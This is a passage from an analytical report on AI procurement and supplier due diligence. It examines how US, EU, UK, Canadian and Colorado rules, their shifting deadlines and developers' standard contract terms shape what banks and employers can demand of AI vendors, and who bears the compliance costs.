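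The two positions are closer than they sound, because a bank can test what an application does without understanding the model underneath. Suppose it has an AI assistant summarise 300 loan files and finds an invented fact in six of the summaries. The observed error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The bank can decide whether that is acceptable for internal notes or for letters to customers. The result holds only until the supplier changes the model, so the bank has good reason to require notice of changes. A bank that has classified the assistant as a productivity tool has no validator to run the test and nobody responsible for asking for notice.

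In the earlier cases, customers had the power to make suppliers improve. Here the bank wanted the product immediately, and used its control over how the tool was classified to avoid asking for improvements. Validation would have taken staff time right away and put the bank months behind competitors, while the risk of criticism was distant and shared with every other bank that had made the same choice. FDIC examiners had a question about models missing from the inventory, but most banks still left these tools off.

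Rules with legal force are also vulnerable to relabelling, though less so. Legislators rather than banks wrote the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a bank that labels its CV-ranking tool "recruiter productivity software" would be wrong, though it could still believe the label until somebody checked.

### What has happened since April

When the agencies replaced SR 11-7, they planned to ask the industry "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. They had not done so by June. They almost certainly had not by 2 December either, because the three agencies intended to issue the request together and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to that date, does not list it.

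Examiners kept asking about AI anyway. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) cites three people familiar with the matter who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The questions covered suppliers, subcontractors, client data, plans for failures and whether the bank could switch a system off. One of the three said AI came up in every examination. The sources also said the regulators weren't yet telling banks what to do. But a bank that has to explain its supplier's subcontractors to an examiner must get their names from the supplier.

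On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a written framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. OCC (2026) lists sixteen areas that examiners may consider, including risk from suppliers, but sets no requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the framework still gives banks insight into what examiners may look at, much as SR 11-7 did.

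The OCC's framework also makes it less useful for a bank to relabel a system as, say, a productivity tool. Examiners may grade a system by the consequences of its failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

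Examiners' questions may also reach suppliers from two other sources. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk levels in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them well below the $30 billion line. In the same month, the federal agencies proposed new non-binding guidance on suppliers of every kind, and the comment period was later extended to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The bank regulators plan to replace their existing supplier guidance with the proposal. Until then, the existing guidance remains in effect and banks can cite it.

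Meanwhile, regulators have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. In August the OCC issued a final rule on Matters Requiring Attention, the written findings examiners use to tell a bank to fix a problem. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for such criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI. Examiners in late 2026 therefore have more questions to ask about AI than in 2011, but less scope to act on the answers.

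Evidence of what banks now demand of suppliers is scarce. The closest source is Risk.net's 2026 study of model risk management at 44 banks, which covers their internal practices. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third have partly automated their testing of generative AI. The study also found that a third keep no logs for these models, that model risk teams have more AI work but no more staff, and that most banks expect scrutiny to ease in the US and tighten in Europe. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five use tools to monitor whether human checks on generative AI are effective.

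None of this shows whether banks dropped their requests to suppliers, but their interests suggest which ones they would drop. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion using a bought model that predicts 2% of the money will go to borrowers who default. If the true figure is 2.6% and the bank loses 60% of what it lent them, it loses $3.6 million more than the model implied, so it has reason to keep demanding test results for that model whatever the regulators write. It has less reason to do so for a CV-ranking tool that overlooks suitable women, because most of the harm falls on the applicants and hardly any of it appears in the bank's accounts. The 2026 guidance makes a similar distinction by limiting model risk to financial consequences. Some demands should also remain in force under contracts signed before April, since a supplier that promised a yearly test report still owes it.

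### Britain and Canada

Two other regulators moved in the opposite direction and, unlike the Americans in 2011, gave banks a start date. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 on 17 May 2023, to take effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. By the start date, the authority expected each of these banks to have compared its practices with the new principles and planned how to close any gaps, but not to have closed them all.

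Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions allowed more time, almost twenty months. It published the final version of Guideline E-23, which covers insurers as well as banks, on 11 September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The 2023 draft had proposed July 2025, so the effective date was also postponed.

Both regulators defined a model broadly enough that a bank in London or Toronto would find it much harder than an American bank to argue that an assistant falls outside the rules because it writes sentences. The British definition covers qualitative output as well as numbers. The Canadian one mentions AI and machine learning and covers methods that generate "results", a word broad enough to include a written summary.

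As with the AI Act's dates, much depends on how long a contract runs. A one-year contract that a British bank signed on the day SS1/23 came out would have ended the day before the guidance took effect, whereas a two-year contract that a Canadian bank signed on 1 October 2025 runs five months past the start of E-23. Banks send their questionnaires privately, so it is hard to tell whether they pressed suppliers before the guidance took effect. The British regulator expects banks to make sure that models they buy meet the validation standards they apply to their own, and they can hardly do that without evidence from the supplier. A supplier that sells the same model in New York and London will probably have to prepare that evidence for its British customers, so an American bank that still wants it may only need to ask for it.

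## How have AI buyers behaved as the AI Act's dates approached and moved?

In April 2026, American banks lost the guidance they used to cite to suppliers. That summer, the amended AI Act postponed the EU's duties for recruitment tools from August 2026 to December 2027. If customers ask suppliers for evidence mainly because a deadline is coming, their requests should have fallen that year.

In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, an IAPP article published after legislators agreed on the delay in May 2026, Abhishek Sharma predicts that buyers will keep questioning suppliers about the Act. He expects many suppliers outside the EU to get their first serious question about it from a customer rather than a regulator. He argues that contract renewals, supplier risk reviews and evidence files for the board keep their own dates when a legal deadline moves. He thinks buyers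 now have more reason to ask, because some suppliers will use the extra time to put off gathering evidence. Sharma founded an advisory firm, Move78 International, and suppliers who believe him are possible clients.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, also predicts that the Act's requirements will spread abroad through contracts, procurement standards and supplier relationships. It warns the EU against imposing duties that suppliers in those countries can't interpret or show they have met. Like Sharma's article, it explains how buyers' requests would reach suppliers but doesn't count those requests.

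### What the claim predicts

A question can stay on a purchasing form after a deadline has passed or moved simply because nobody deletes it. The supplier does most of the work of answering, so the buyer saves itself little work by shortening the form. But the bank in the example could keep asking for separate results for men and women and stop minding if the supplier leaves the box empty, in which case the question would no longer put pressure on the supplier. A test of Sharma's claim should therefore measure how often buyers reject suppliers over their answers, as well as how often they ask the questions.

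His further point, that the delay gives buyers more reason to ask, is true only for some. A bank, for example, should press its supplier harder if their contract runs past December 2027 and the supplier has stopped testing.

Buyers also had to make decisions while the date was in doubt. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case, but the legal date remained 2 August 2026 until six days beforehand. A bank that signed a one-year contract for the CV-ranking tool on 1 January 2026 would face the high-risk duties during the contract only if legislators kept the old date.

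In the earlier calculation, asking was worthwhile whenever there was more than a one in six chance that the duties would apply to the bank. If the bank was unsure only about the date, it should have kept asking until it thought the delay was more than 83% likely. Few buyers could have been that sure in November, but most could have been after Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May.

If buyers were following the Act's dates, they probably dropped their high-risk questions around May or June 2026 but kept their questions about chatbots, because the transparency duties still started that August. If Sharma is right, neither kind of question is likely to have become rarer.

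### What firms said about their own readiness

Nobody has run that test, but several organisations have surveyed firms about the Act. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, published its *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025). The consulting firm EY surveyed Polish companies, and Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) reports the results. *UK firms overconfident on EU AI Act as fines mount* (Williams, 2025) describes a survey commissioned by Conga, which sells software for quotes and contracts. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) questioned people who work on AI projects, many of them in research and consulting. Ethisphere, which sells services to compliance departments, asked those departments about their own use of AI.

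| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littler | 402 lawyers, HR staff and executives across Europe | August–September 2025 | 18% very prepared, 20% not at all prepared |
| Conga, reported by Williams | 1,501 people in sales, revenue and legal jobs | September 2025 | 89% in the UK, 82% in Germany and 68% in France believe they are ready |
| EY, reported by Poland Insight | 499 medium and large Polish firms | October–December 2025 | 71% have started or are in the middle of the work |
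| Lai and colleagues | 15 practitioners | February–March 2026 | One organisation has fully implemented its requirements |
| Ethisphere | 134 organisations, mostly large | June–July 2026 | 85% have a written AI policy, 32% monitor or audit the use of AI tools |

Much of the apparent contradiction between the Littler and Conga surveys, taken within weeks of each other, probably comes from their wording. Littler let people choose a degree of preparedness, and 80% said they were at least somewhat prepared, which is close to Conga's figures. Depending on how readiness is defined, either one firm in five or four in five counted as ready for the AI Act that autumn.

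Littler asked the 80% which steps they had taken. It found that 51% had reviewed or updated a policy on AI use, 47% had identified their obligations, and 40% were training staff. Only 34% had audited their use of AI or assessed its risks, and 29% had put somebody in charge. So only about 27% of the whole sample had checked what AI they used, which an employer must do before it can send the right questions to the right suppliers.

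Ethisphere found a similar gap the following summer, when legislators had nearly settled the delay. Most compliance teams had a policy and a list of approved tools, but only 15% required staff to document work done with AI, and only 11% felt very prepared to answer questions about it from a regulator, an auditor or their board. Firms seem to write policies first and look at their systems later, if at all, much as banks changed their accounting before they changed their business when Basel III was pending.

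Conga's survey comes closest to procurement, because 40% of its UK respondents said they had renegotiated contracts in the past year. They gave "regulatory or tariff pressures" as the reason, so it is unclear how many did so because of AI rules. The cause of the fines that 30% reported is also unclear, though they could not have come from high-risk duties, which did not yet apply. Williams also writes that software for quotes and contracts will often count as high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention it, and Conga would benefit if its customers believed the claim.

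EY's survey is the best suited to showing change because the firm repeated it. The share of companies that had started or were in the middle of the work rose from 58% to 71% in a year, while the share only planning to begin fell from 17% to 8%. If the earlier sample was about as large, the rise is too big to be due to chance. However, EY didn't check what these companies were doing, and it sells help with the work. It also ran the survey both before and after the Commission's proposal of 19 November, so many of the answers may predate the proposal.

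Littler found almost no change between 2024 and 2025. Its sample covers many countries, and a quarter of its respondents work for firms with 100 or fewer employees, whereas EY excluded small firms. Companies can also be busier without feeling better prepared. Littler notes that by August 2025 only eight of the 27 EU countries had announced their AI regulators, so firms in most countries had no regulator to consult.

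Some firms did not know which duties they would have under the Act. *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a 2025 survey by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, found that 61% of respondents called their organisation a deployer, 14% called it a provider, and 25% were unsure. Yet 28% said they were developing AI tools in-house, which usually makes a firm a provider, so at least half of these developers did not call themselves providers. The distinction affects procurement because a provider has to get technical information from its model supplier, while a deployer mainly needs instructions and test results for a finished product. Asked which part of the Act would cost them most, 13% chose checks on third parties, behind data management and AI governance at 19% each.

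Lai and colleagues had only 15 respondents but asked more detailed questions. Eight respondents named contractual or commercial consequences among the main risks of failing to comply, while twelve named legal liability and ten named damage to reputation. Even if the sample were random, the true share naming contractual or commercial consequences could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths. The sample was not random, as Lai and colleagues recruited through their own networks, and they expect that people interested in the Act were more likely to answer.

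The more useful results help explain why evidence is hard to produce. Seven respondents said their data did not cover subgroups well enough, and the CV-ranking supplier would need that coverage to report separate results for men and women. Nearly half spent under ten hours a month mapping and checking their legal obligations, and one said the main challenge was finding capacity for the Act under daily delivery pressure. None of the organisations yet collected compliance evidence automatically. Respondents with high-risk projects scored 40 out of 100 on a readiness index, against 60 for the others. The first group had only five people, so the difference may be chance, but those who know the duties best may also judge themselves most harshly.

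Self-reported readiness is generally weak evidence of what a firm has done. People like to look competent, and those who don't know what the law requires can't judge how far they are from meeting it. Survey sponsors also often profit from alarming results. Far more companies expected to be ready for GDPR than were. More importantly, none of these results measures how many buyers asked a supplier for evidence or rejected one that had none.

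### Requests before any duty applied

*Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (Ettinger, 2025), an MBA dissertation, draws on 16 interviews from November and December 2024, before the first duties under the Act applied. Most participants worked in enterprise architecture, the department that keeps track of a large organisation's software and how it fits together. One said that firms "like PwC", which would carry out audits, were starting to ask for a list of every application that used generative AI or machine learning.

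Companies can pass auditors' questions on to suppliers, as they do with customers' questions. Suppliers add AI features to products that customers already use, so a company can't list every application with AI in it from its own records alone and has to ask its suppliers. PwC also sells advice on AI, so it may have wanted the list for more than its audit work.

Other participants described changes inside their own companies. One had added a separate AI track to the process for approving new software. Another wanted to assess AI use earlier, while the company was still choosing what to buy. A third had begun preparing because nobody else in the company cared yet, and expected the others to start caring in nine or ten months, when it would be too late. But a fourth was not aware that the company's risk checks took any account of the Act.

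This is evidence that the Act changed behaviour before it applied, but there isn't much of it. Only one of the 25 remarks on the Act in Ettinger's appendix mentions auditors' requests, and none describes a customer asking for evidence. Ettinger works for SAP LeanIX, which sells software for keeping lists of applications, so people who keep such lists were probably overrepresented among his contacts.

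### What nobody has counted

The best evidence would be documents such as tenders, suppliers' public statements, certificates and contract terms, dated before and after 19 November 2025. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of any of these, so Sharma's claim remains untested.

The closest evidence is *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) by Sprinkling Act, a firm that advises companies on preparing for the Act. Between 10 and 12 April 2026, the firm checked what 50 European AI companies had published about themselves, including suppliers of recruitment, health and financial software. It judged that 74% sold something high-risk, but 48 of the 50 had no public position on the Act. None of the 14 that already held a licence or certificate for their sector, such as a banking licence or a medical device mark, had worked out what the Act would add.

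If customers had been pressing these companies hard, more of them might have published a standard answer, as Proofpoint did for banks that asked about SR 11-7. But a supplier can answer each customer privately, and its lawyers may prefer that because anyone can see a mistake in a public statement. Sprinkling Act contacted none of the companies, so it could not have seen private answers. It also looked only once, five months after the Commission proposed the delay, so its figures can't show whether suppliers said less publicly after the proposal.

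Tenders would be the easiest to count. Public bodies in the EU have to publish their larger ones in an online database, Tenders Electronic Daily, and a researcher could work out each month what share of the tenders for AI systems included a request for evidence under the Act. Questions about chatbots would serve as a comparison, since the date for the chatbot rules did not move. The researcher would also have to read the attachments, where buyers often put the detailed requirements. The result would be weak evidence about private buyers such as the bank.

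Certificates would reflect changes in buyers' behaviour more slowly, because a supplier needs months to prepare for an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate from early 2026 probably reflects a decision made before the delay was proposed. Contract terms would be the most direct evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

### Relief and paused work

EU banks welcomed the delay in June 2026, according to Clancy (2026) in the Risk.net article *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. This fits poorly with Sharma's claim, since banks are among the buyers with the strictest supplier reviews.

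Banks that were relieved by the delay may still have sent their suppliers the same questionnaires. They build some high-risk systems themselves, such as credit-scoring models, and the delay gave them more time to bring those up to standard. They also still had a deadline in August, when they had to start telling customers if they were talking to a chatbot. Even so, a bank that needed more time itself is in a weak position to demand a supplier's test results right away.

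In EY's survey, 16% of Polish companies had tried to implement the Act and then paused, which is the clearest sign of firms stopping work. The share was the same a year earlier, before the Commission had proposed any delay, so the pauses may not be a response to the delay. An EY partner suggests that these firms had trouble interpreting the rules or lacked the organisation to apply them. The standards were late throughout, which could also have kept a company stuck for the whole year.

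Ethisphere, by contrast, concludes from its own survey that compliance teams are not waiting for Brussels. Only 2% of respondents said regulatory uncertainty was holding back responsible use of AI, while the top answers were unreliable output and the risk of leaking confidential data. But Ethisphere asked what kept people from using AI, not what made them prepare for the Act, so the answers can't show whether anybody slowed down when the date moved.

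### Colorado

Colorado adopted the first comprehensive AI law in the United States in May 2024. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had blocked enforcement of the original law on 27 April. The original law never took effect, and its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

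Colorado's 2024 law would have required employers to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of their high-risk systems, review them every year and make disclosures about discrimination. Its replacement drops most of these duties. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no governance duties under the new law, though it suggests that companies keep an inventory of their AI. Proskauer, another law firm, advised employers who had been preparing for June to plan instead for the new duties, which centre on notices, records and human review.

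A Denver buyer who acted early on the old law would have wasted some effort. Suppose an employer there signed a three-year contract for the CV-ranking tool in January 2025 and had the supplier promise any impact assessments the Colorado AI Act required. The Act never required any, so the supplier can reasonably say it owes none. If the contract instead called for a yearly test on CVs from men and women, the supplier still has to run it.

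In 2027, employers will still need some of the other information that they requested from suppliers in 2025. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), Colorado's new law requires developers to tell deployers what a tool is for, its known limits, the categories of data used in training and how to use it properly. If a tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, including the tool's role, which it can't do without the supplier's help.

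Buyers' reason for questioning suppliers also changed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe liability under the old law as joint and several, so a claimant could collect the whole sum from either the developer or the deployer. Under the new law, each pays according to its fault, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and puts 30% of the fault on the supplier and the rest on the employer, the employer owes $70,000 and no longer risks paying the supplier's share. This gives suppliers a reason to describe the intended use narrowly and buyers a reason to get every planned use written into the contract.

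Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that Colorado's new law covers any tool that makes, guides or assists an important decision about a person and has more than a trivial effect on the outcome. The CV-ranking tool would count, and small employers are not exempt. California's rules for automated decisions start on the same day but cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement. They don't apply if the recruiter knows how to read the scores, weighs them against other information and has the power to change the decision. The same tool could therefore be covered in Colorado, exempt in California and high-risk in the EU. A supplier that sells in all three may find it simplest to prepare one set of answers for the strictest customer.

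Companies are again asking for more time. The attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October kept the 1 January 2027 date, but his office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement doesn't bind anyone and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber wants the rules to apply no sooner than twelve months after the final version appears, or else to include a grace period or staged dates.

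The January date still stood when Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November. Even if it holds, enforcement in Colorado will probably be light in the first year, because until 2030 a company has 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. No published count shows whether buyers in the state kept asking suppliers for evidence as the old law was delayed and then dropped. An employer that needs a supplier's explanation within 30 days of rejecting someone can't rely on an authority that allows 60 days for corrections, so it will want its own deadline in the contract.

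## Can buyers make AI suppliers accept such terms, and who pays?

Whether a supplier will sign a contract containing the employer's own deadline depends mostly on how much each side would lose if the sale fell through. The firm behind the CV-ranking tool needs the bank's business, so it will agree to a lot. But when that firm is the customer, renting the tool's AI model from a large developer, it has almost no say over the terms.

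### One firm, two sales

Suppose the supplier earns €3 million a year from ten customers, and the bank pays €300,000 of that. Losing the bank would cost the supplier a tenth of its income. The bank could buy a similar tool elsewhere, so it can probably insist on the yearly test with 1,000 CVs.

Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, describes large, sophisticated buyers using this advantage to push for performance warranties and audit rights. He leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis and reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds. Suppliers resist some of these terms, but he thinks the balance is slowly shifting toward buyers, at least where AI does critical work. He gives no counts, and buyers that hire a firm like his probably have more bargaining power than most.

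Suppose the supplier pays €24,000 a year for access to a leading model. The developer gains little by negotiating with a customer this small, since a few days of a lawyer's time could use up the year's profit from the contract. The supplier therefore accepts standard terms, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses that use its Claude models. The table compares these with terms the bank might require.

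| | What the supplier promises the bank (invented) | What the supplier gets under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool shortlists at least 55% of suitable men and of suitable women | The service comes "as is", with no promise that outputs are accurate |
| Length | Two years | Anthropic may end the contract at 30 days' notice |
| Changes to the contract | Both sides must agree | Anthropic may change the terms at 30 days' notice |
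| Damages | Up to a year's fees, €300,000 | Up to a year's fees, €24,000, and nothing for lost business |
| Claims by outsiders | Supplier covers discrimination claims | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims |
| Compliance with the law | Tool meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements from delivery | Each side obeys the laws that apply to its own part |

The supplier has to cover the difference between the two columns. Suppose the developer updates the model and the tool starts to miss more suitable women. The supplier fails the yearly test and misses the deadline for repairs, and the bank spends €150,000 on a replacement and on rereading applications. The supplier owes the bank the whole amount but could recover at most €24,000 from the developer, and probably nothing, because the developer never promised accuracy. The supplier, a firm of thirty people, would therefore lose at least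 €126,000. If it had limited its liability to €100,000, it would lose at least €76,000 and the bank would lose €50,000.

Other developers also leave most of the risk with the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found that 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools consistently make users responsible for correctness and legal compliance. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored its safety features. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit and Blankvoort, 2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's perspective and found that all six disclaim the quality of the service, whether or not the user pays. Neither study covers recruitment tools, but a supplier that dislikes one developer's terms would probably find similar ones elsewhere. *Distinguishing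 Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) attributes "immense market power" to these developers because there are so few.

Model updates are a particular problem for the supplier. Under its standard business agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and notifies the customer if an update materially reduces the services' functionality. A change that lowered the tool's result for women from 56% to 50% might not trigger that notice.

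A very large customer can get more concessions. Under a version of OpenAI's terms for US government buyers, later policy changes bind the customer only if it agrees to them or the law requires them, though using a new service counts as agreeing. The Dutch government also got changes from Microsoft that ordinary customers could not have negotiated. By contrast, a small law office is in much the same position as the CV supplier. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns lawyers that some suppliers will refuse to cover claims over personal data, and may ask the customer to cover claims over whatever it enters into the system.

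### What AI contracts promise

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published in 2025 by CodeX, Stanford University's legal technology centre. Mack compared AI suppliers' contracts with those for ordinary software rented online, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts as fair.

| Term in the contract | AI | Ordinary software |
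|---|---|---|
| Supplier promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Supplier warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Supplier limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Supplier may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The second row matters most for the bank. If the supplier warrants that the tool matches its documentation, and the documentation gives separate accuracy figures for men and women, the bank can hold the supplier to those figures. A promise to obey all applicable laws gives the bank less protection while the high-risk duties are pending. Anthropic makes such a promise only for the laws that apply to providing its service. The customer is responsible for complying with the laws that apply to its use, which for a recruitment tool include discrimination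 law.

Mack describes the sample only as a selection of contracts from various AI suppliers, drawn from a platform with thousands of IT agreements. She doesn't say how many were AI contracts, how old they were, or whether customers had already negotiated them. If TermScout had 100 AI contracts, chosen at random, the true share promising legal compliance would probably be between 11% and 26%, well below the 36% for ordinary software. If it had only 20, the range would be about 6% to 38%, and the gap might be due to chance. TermScout also sells certification, so it benefits if buyers worry about unfair contracts.

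Nobody seems to have published a newer count. If Shelkey is right that accuracy thresholds are becoming more common, the figures for large deals may have improved since 2025. Standard terms for small customers probably haven't changed as much.

### Answering for somebody else's model

The supplier's customers ask about the whole tool, including the part the supplier didn't build. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this case with development and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their hypothetical tool uses another company's model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They turned the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions for providers to ask themselves.

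One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. A provider can gather some evidence on this without seeing inside the model, by running the kind of sensitivity analysis that bank validators use. If it uses an open model, it can also analyse how the model weighs each feature. Punzi and colleagues note that firms often choose closed models anyway, because they perform better and seem more reliable.

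A provider whose tool uses another company's closed model can't see the whole computation. The AI Act requires model developers to write two sets of documentation. The fuller set covers the training method and the reasons for the main design choices, and goes only to the AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get a shorter, high-level set, which developers can restrict further to protect trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues find that the voluntary code of practice for model developers leaves this gap largely open. The provider has to show that its tool complies, but the authorities may know more about the model inside it than the provider does.

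In the paper's example the bank is the provider, so a large company can face the same gap, though a small supplier has less chance of persuading the developer to fill it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes firms that build on general-purpose models as dependent on developers' assurances about how the models behave. From December 2027 the CV supplier will be entitled to a written agreement on the information and help it needs. Until then it can only ask, as the bank does, and the developer can easily ignore a customer paying €24,000 a year.

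The supplier can still test the finished tool without the developer's help. If the result for women is poor because of the supplier's own instructions to the model, the supplier can rewrite them. If the model is the cause, the supplier can try to work around the problem or switch to another model, which means testing everything again.

### Suppliers outside the EU

A supplier in Africa selling to an EU bank may not know whether a demand comes from the law or only from the customer. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* divides the exposure of such suppliers into four kinds:

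- Direct legal exposure means that the Act itself applies, for example because an employer in the EU uses a ranking that a tool in Johannesburg produced.
- Contractual exposure arises when a customer puts requirements into an agreement, such as an audit clause or a duty to report incidents.
- Market-access exposure means that a company can't win or keep EU business in practice unless it can show evidence of how it governs its AI.
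- Supervisory or reputational exposure arises when regulators, investors or customers worry about a company's use of AI, even if it is unclear whether the Act applies.

The categories help a supplier decide how to answer. A contract term does not bring a company under the Act, and an EU bank may ask for more than the Act requires because it has its own duties on outsourcing and digital resilience. For example, the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but excludes fraud detection from that category, yet a bank may want the same test results from a fraud-detection supplier in Nairobi as from a credit-scoring supplier. The study advises suppliers to negotiate such requests and to have the contract separate legal duties from the customer's own standards. A small supplier with one large European customer may not be able to push for that.

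The study is desk research that applies the law to invented business cases in four African countries, so it can't show how often suppliers there face each kind of exposure. It also gives August 2026 as the start date for the main high-risk duties, omitting the postponement. That mistake affects the direct legal exposure of a recruitment tool more than the other three kinds.

### Who bears the cost

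Published estimates of the AI Act's costs are high but old. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance, and of up to 17% added to development costs. These are upper limits for full compliance, and answering a questionnaire should cost much less. But €400,000 would be 13% of a year's sales for the CV supplier, and about 0.01% for a company with sales of €3 billion.

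Suppose every supplier has to spend €50,000 on tests and documents, plus €2,000 to adapt them to each customer's questionnaire. The CV supplier, with ten customers, pays €70,000, or €7,000 per customer. A rival with 500 customers pays €1.05 million, or €2,100 per customer, so the small firm has to recover €4,900 more from each customer.

Repeated questionnaires are wasteful, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* suggests that business associations develop common ones. If a common questionnaire cut the cost of each extra customer to €200, the small firm would pay €5,200 per customer and the large one €300. Both would save €1,800 per customer. The gap between them would still be €4,900, because it comes from the cost of the tests and documents, so small suppliers would be no more competitive. Large suppliers may already have most of the saving, since they can refuse individual questionnaires and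 send every customer the same document.

Small firms also have fewer people to do the work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that they often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, which has created a market for automated checking tools. If each of the 488 questions from Punzi and colleagues took half an hour, the list would take 244 hours. Nearly half the respondents in the survey by Lai and colleagues spent under ten hours a month on such work, so at their pace the list would take more than two years.

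Who pays depends on the competition among suppliers. If all the suppliers of CV tools are small, they can pass the cost on to the banks through higher prices. If a large supplier sets the price, small firms have to accept lower profits or leave the market. Buyers may push small firms out faster by preferring suppliers that are easy to check. Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones when GDPR took effect, and proposed US rules raised costs more at smaller companies.

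The AI Act gives small companies some relief. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists priority access to regulators' supervised test environments, dedicated channels for questions, and encouragement to help write standards. The Act's original text also let companies with fewer than ten employees run a simplified quality management system. But this relief concerns only what the authorities require, so a bank can still ask a firm with nine or thirty employees for everything it asks of a multinational.

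### The cap on sustainability questions

EU legislators have dealt with a similar problem in sustainability reporting. Large companies must report on environmental and social matters across their value chain, including their suppliers and customers. To do so, they sent detailed questionnaires to suppliers of every size, according to *EU CSRD and your supply chain*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters. In February 2026 legislators introduced a "value chain cap" in *Directive (EU) 2026/470*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes the cap's aim as preventing "backdoor regulation" of smaller suppliers.

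The cap protects companies with up to 1,000 employees. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million now have to report, and they may not require a protected supplier to give more information than a voluntary reporting standard contains. The supplier has a legal right to decline anything beyond that standard, and contract terms that say otherwise are not binding. A company that stays within the cap still counts as meeting its own duty to report on its value chain, and it may fill gaps with estimates. Because these rules are in a directive, member states have to write them into national law.

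Linklaters tells buyers that they cannot request additional information from protected suppliers, but the European Commission's *Feedback on sustainability reporting standards* (2026) allows such requests if buyers mark which questions go beyond the cap and tell the supplier that it may decline them. The Commission also proposed a shorter list for companies with ten or fewer employees. The voluntary standard entered into force on 24 September 2026, according to XBRL's *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law*, so it is too early to tell whether questionnaires have become shorter.

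The evidence on the burden is thin. The directive's recitals refer to evidence that smaller companies receive "disproportionate requests for information", but give no figures. *By Invitation Only*, a report by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that large corporations and companies linked to US interests were over-represented in closed consultations on the law. The report's criticism is of the whole law, which also cut large companies' reporting duties, and it doesn't show that the cap harms small suppliers. The cap also benefits large companies, because they can meet their duty with less information.

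### Would a cap work for AI?

Copying the sustainability cap directly would change little, because it applies only to questions that a company asks for its sustainability report. Legislators expressly left out questions that a company asks for its own risk management. The bank asks how the tool treats women because it doesn't want to buy a bad tool, so it could describe nearly all its questions as risk management.

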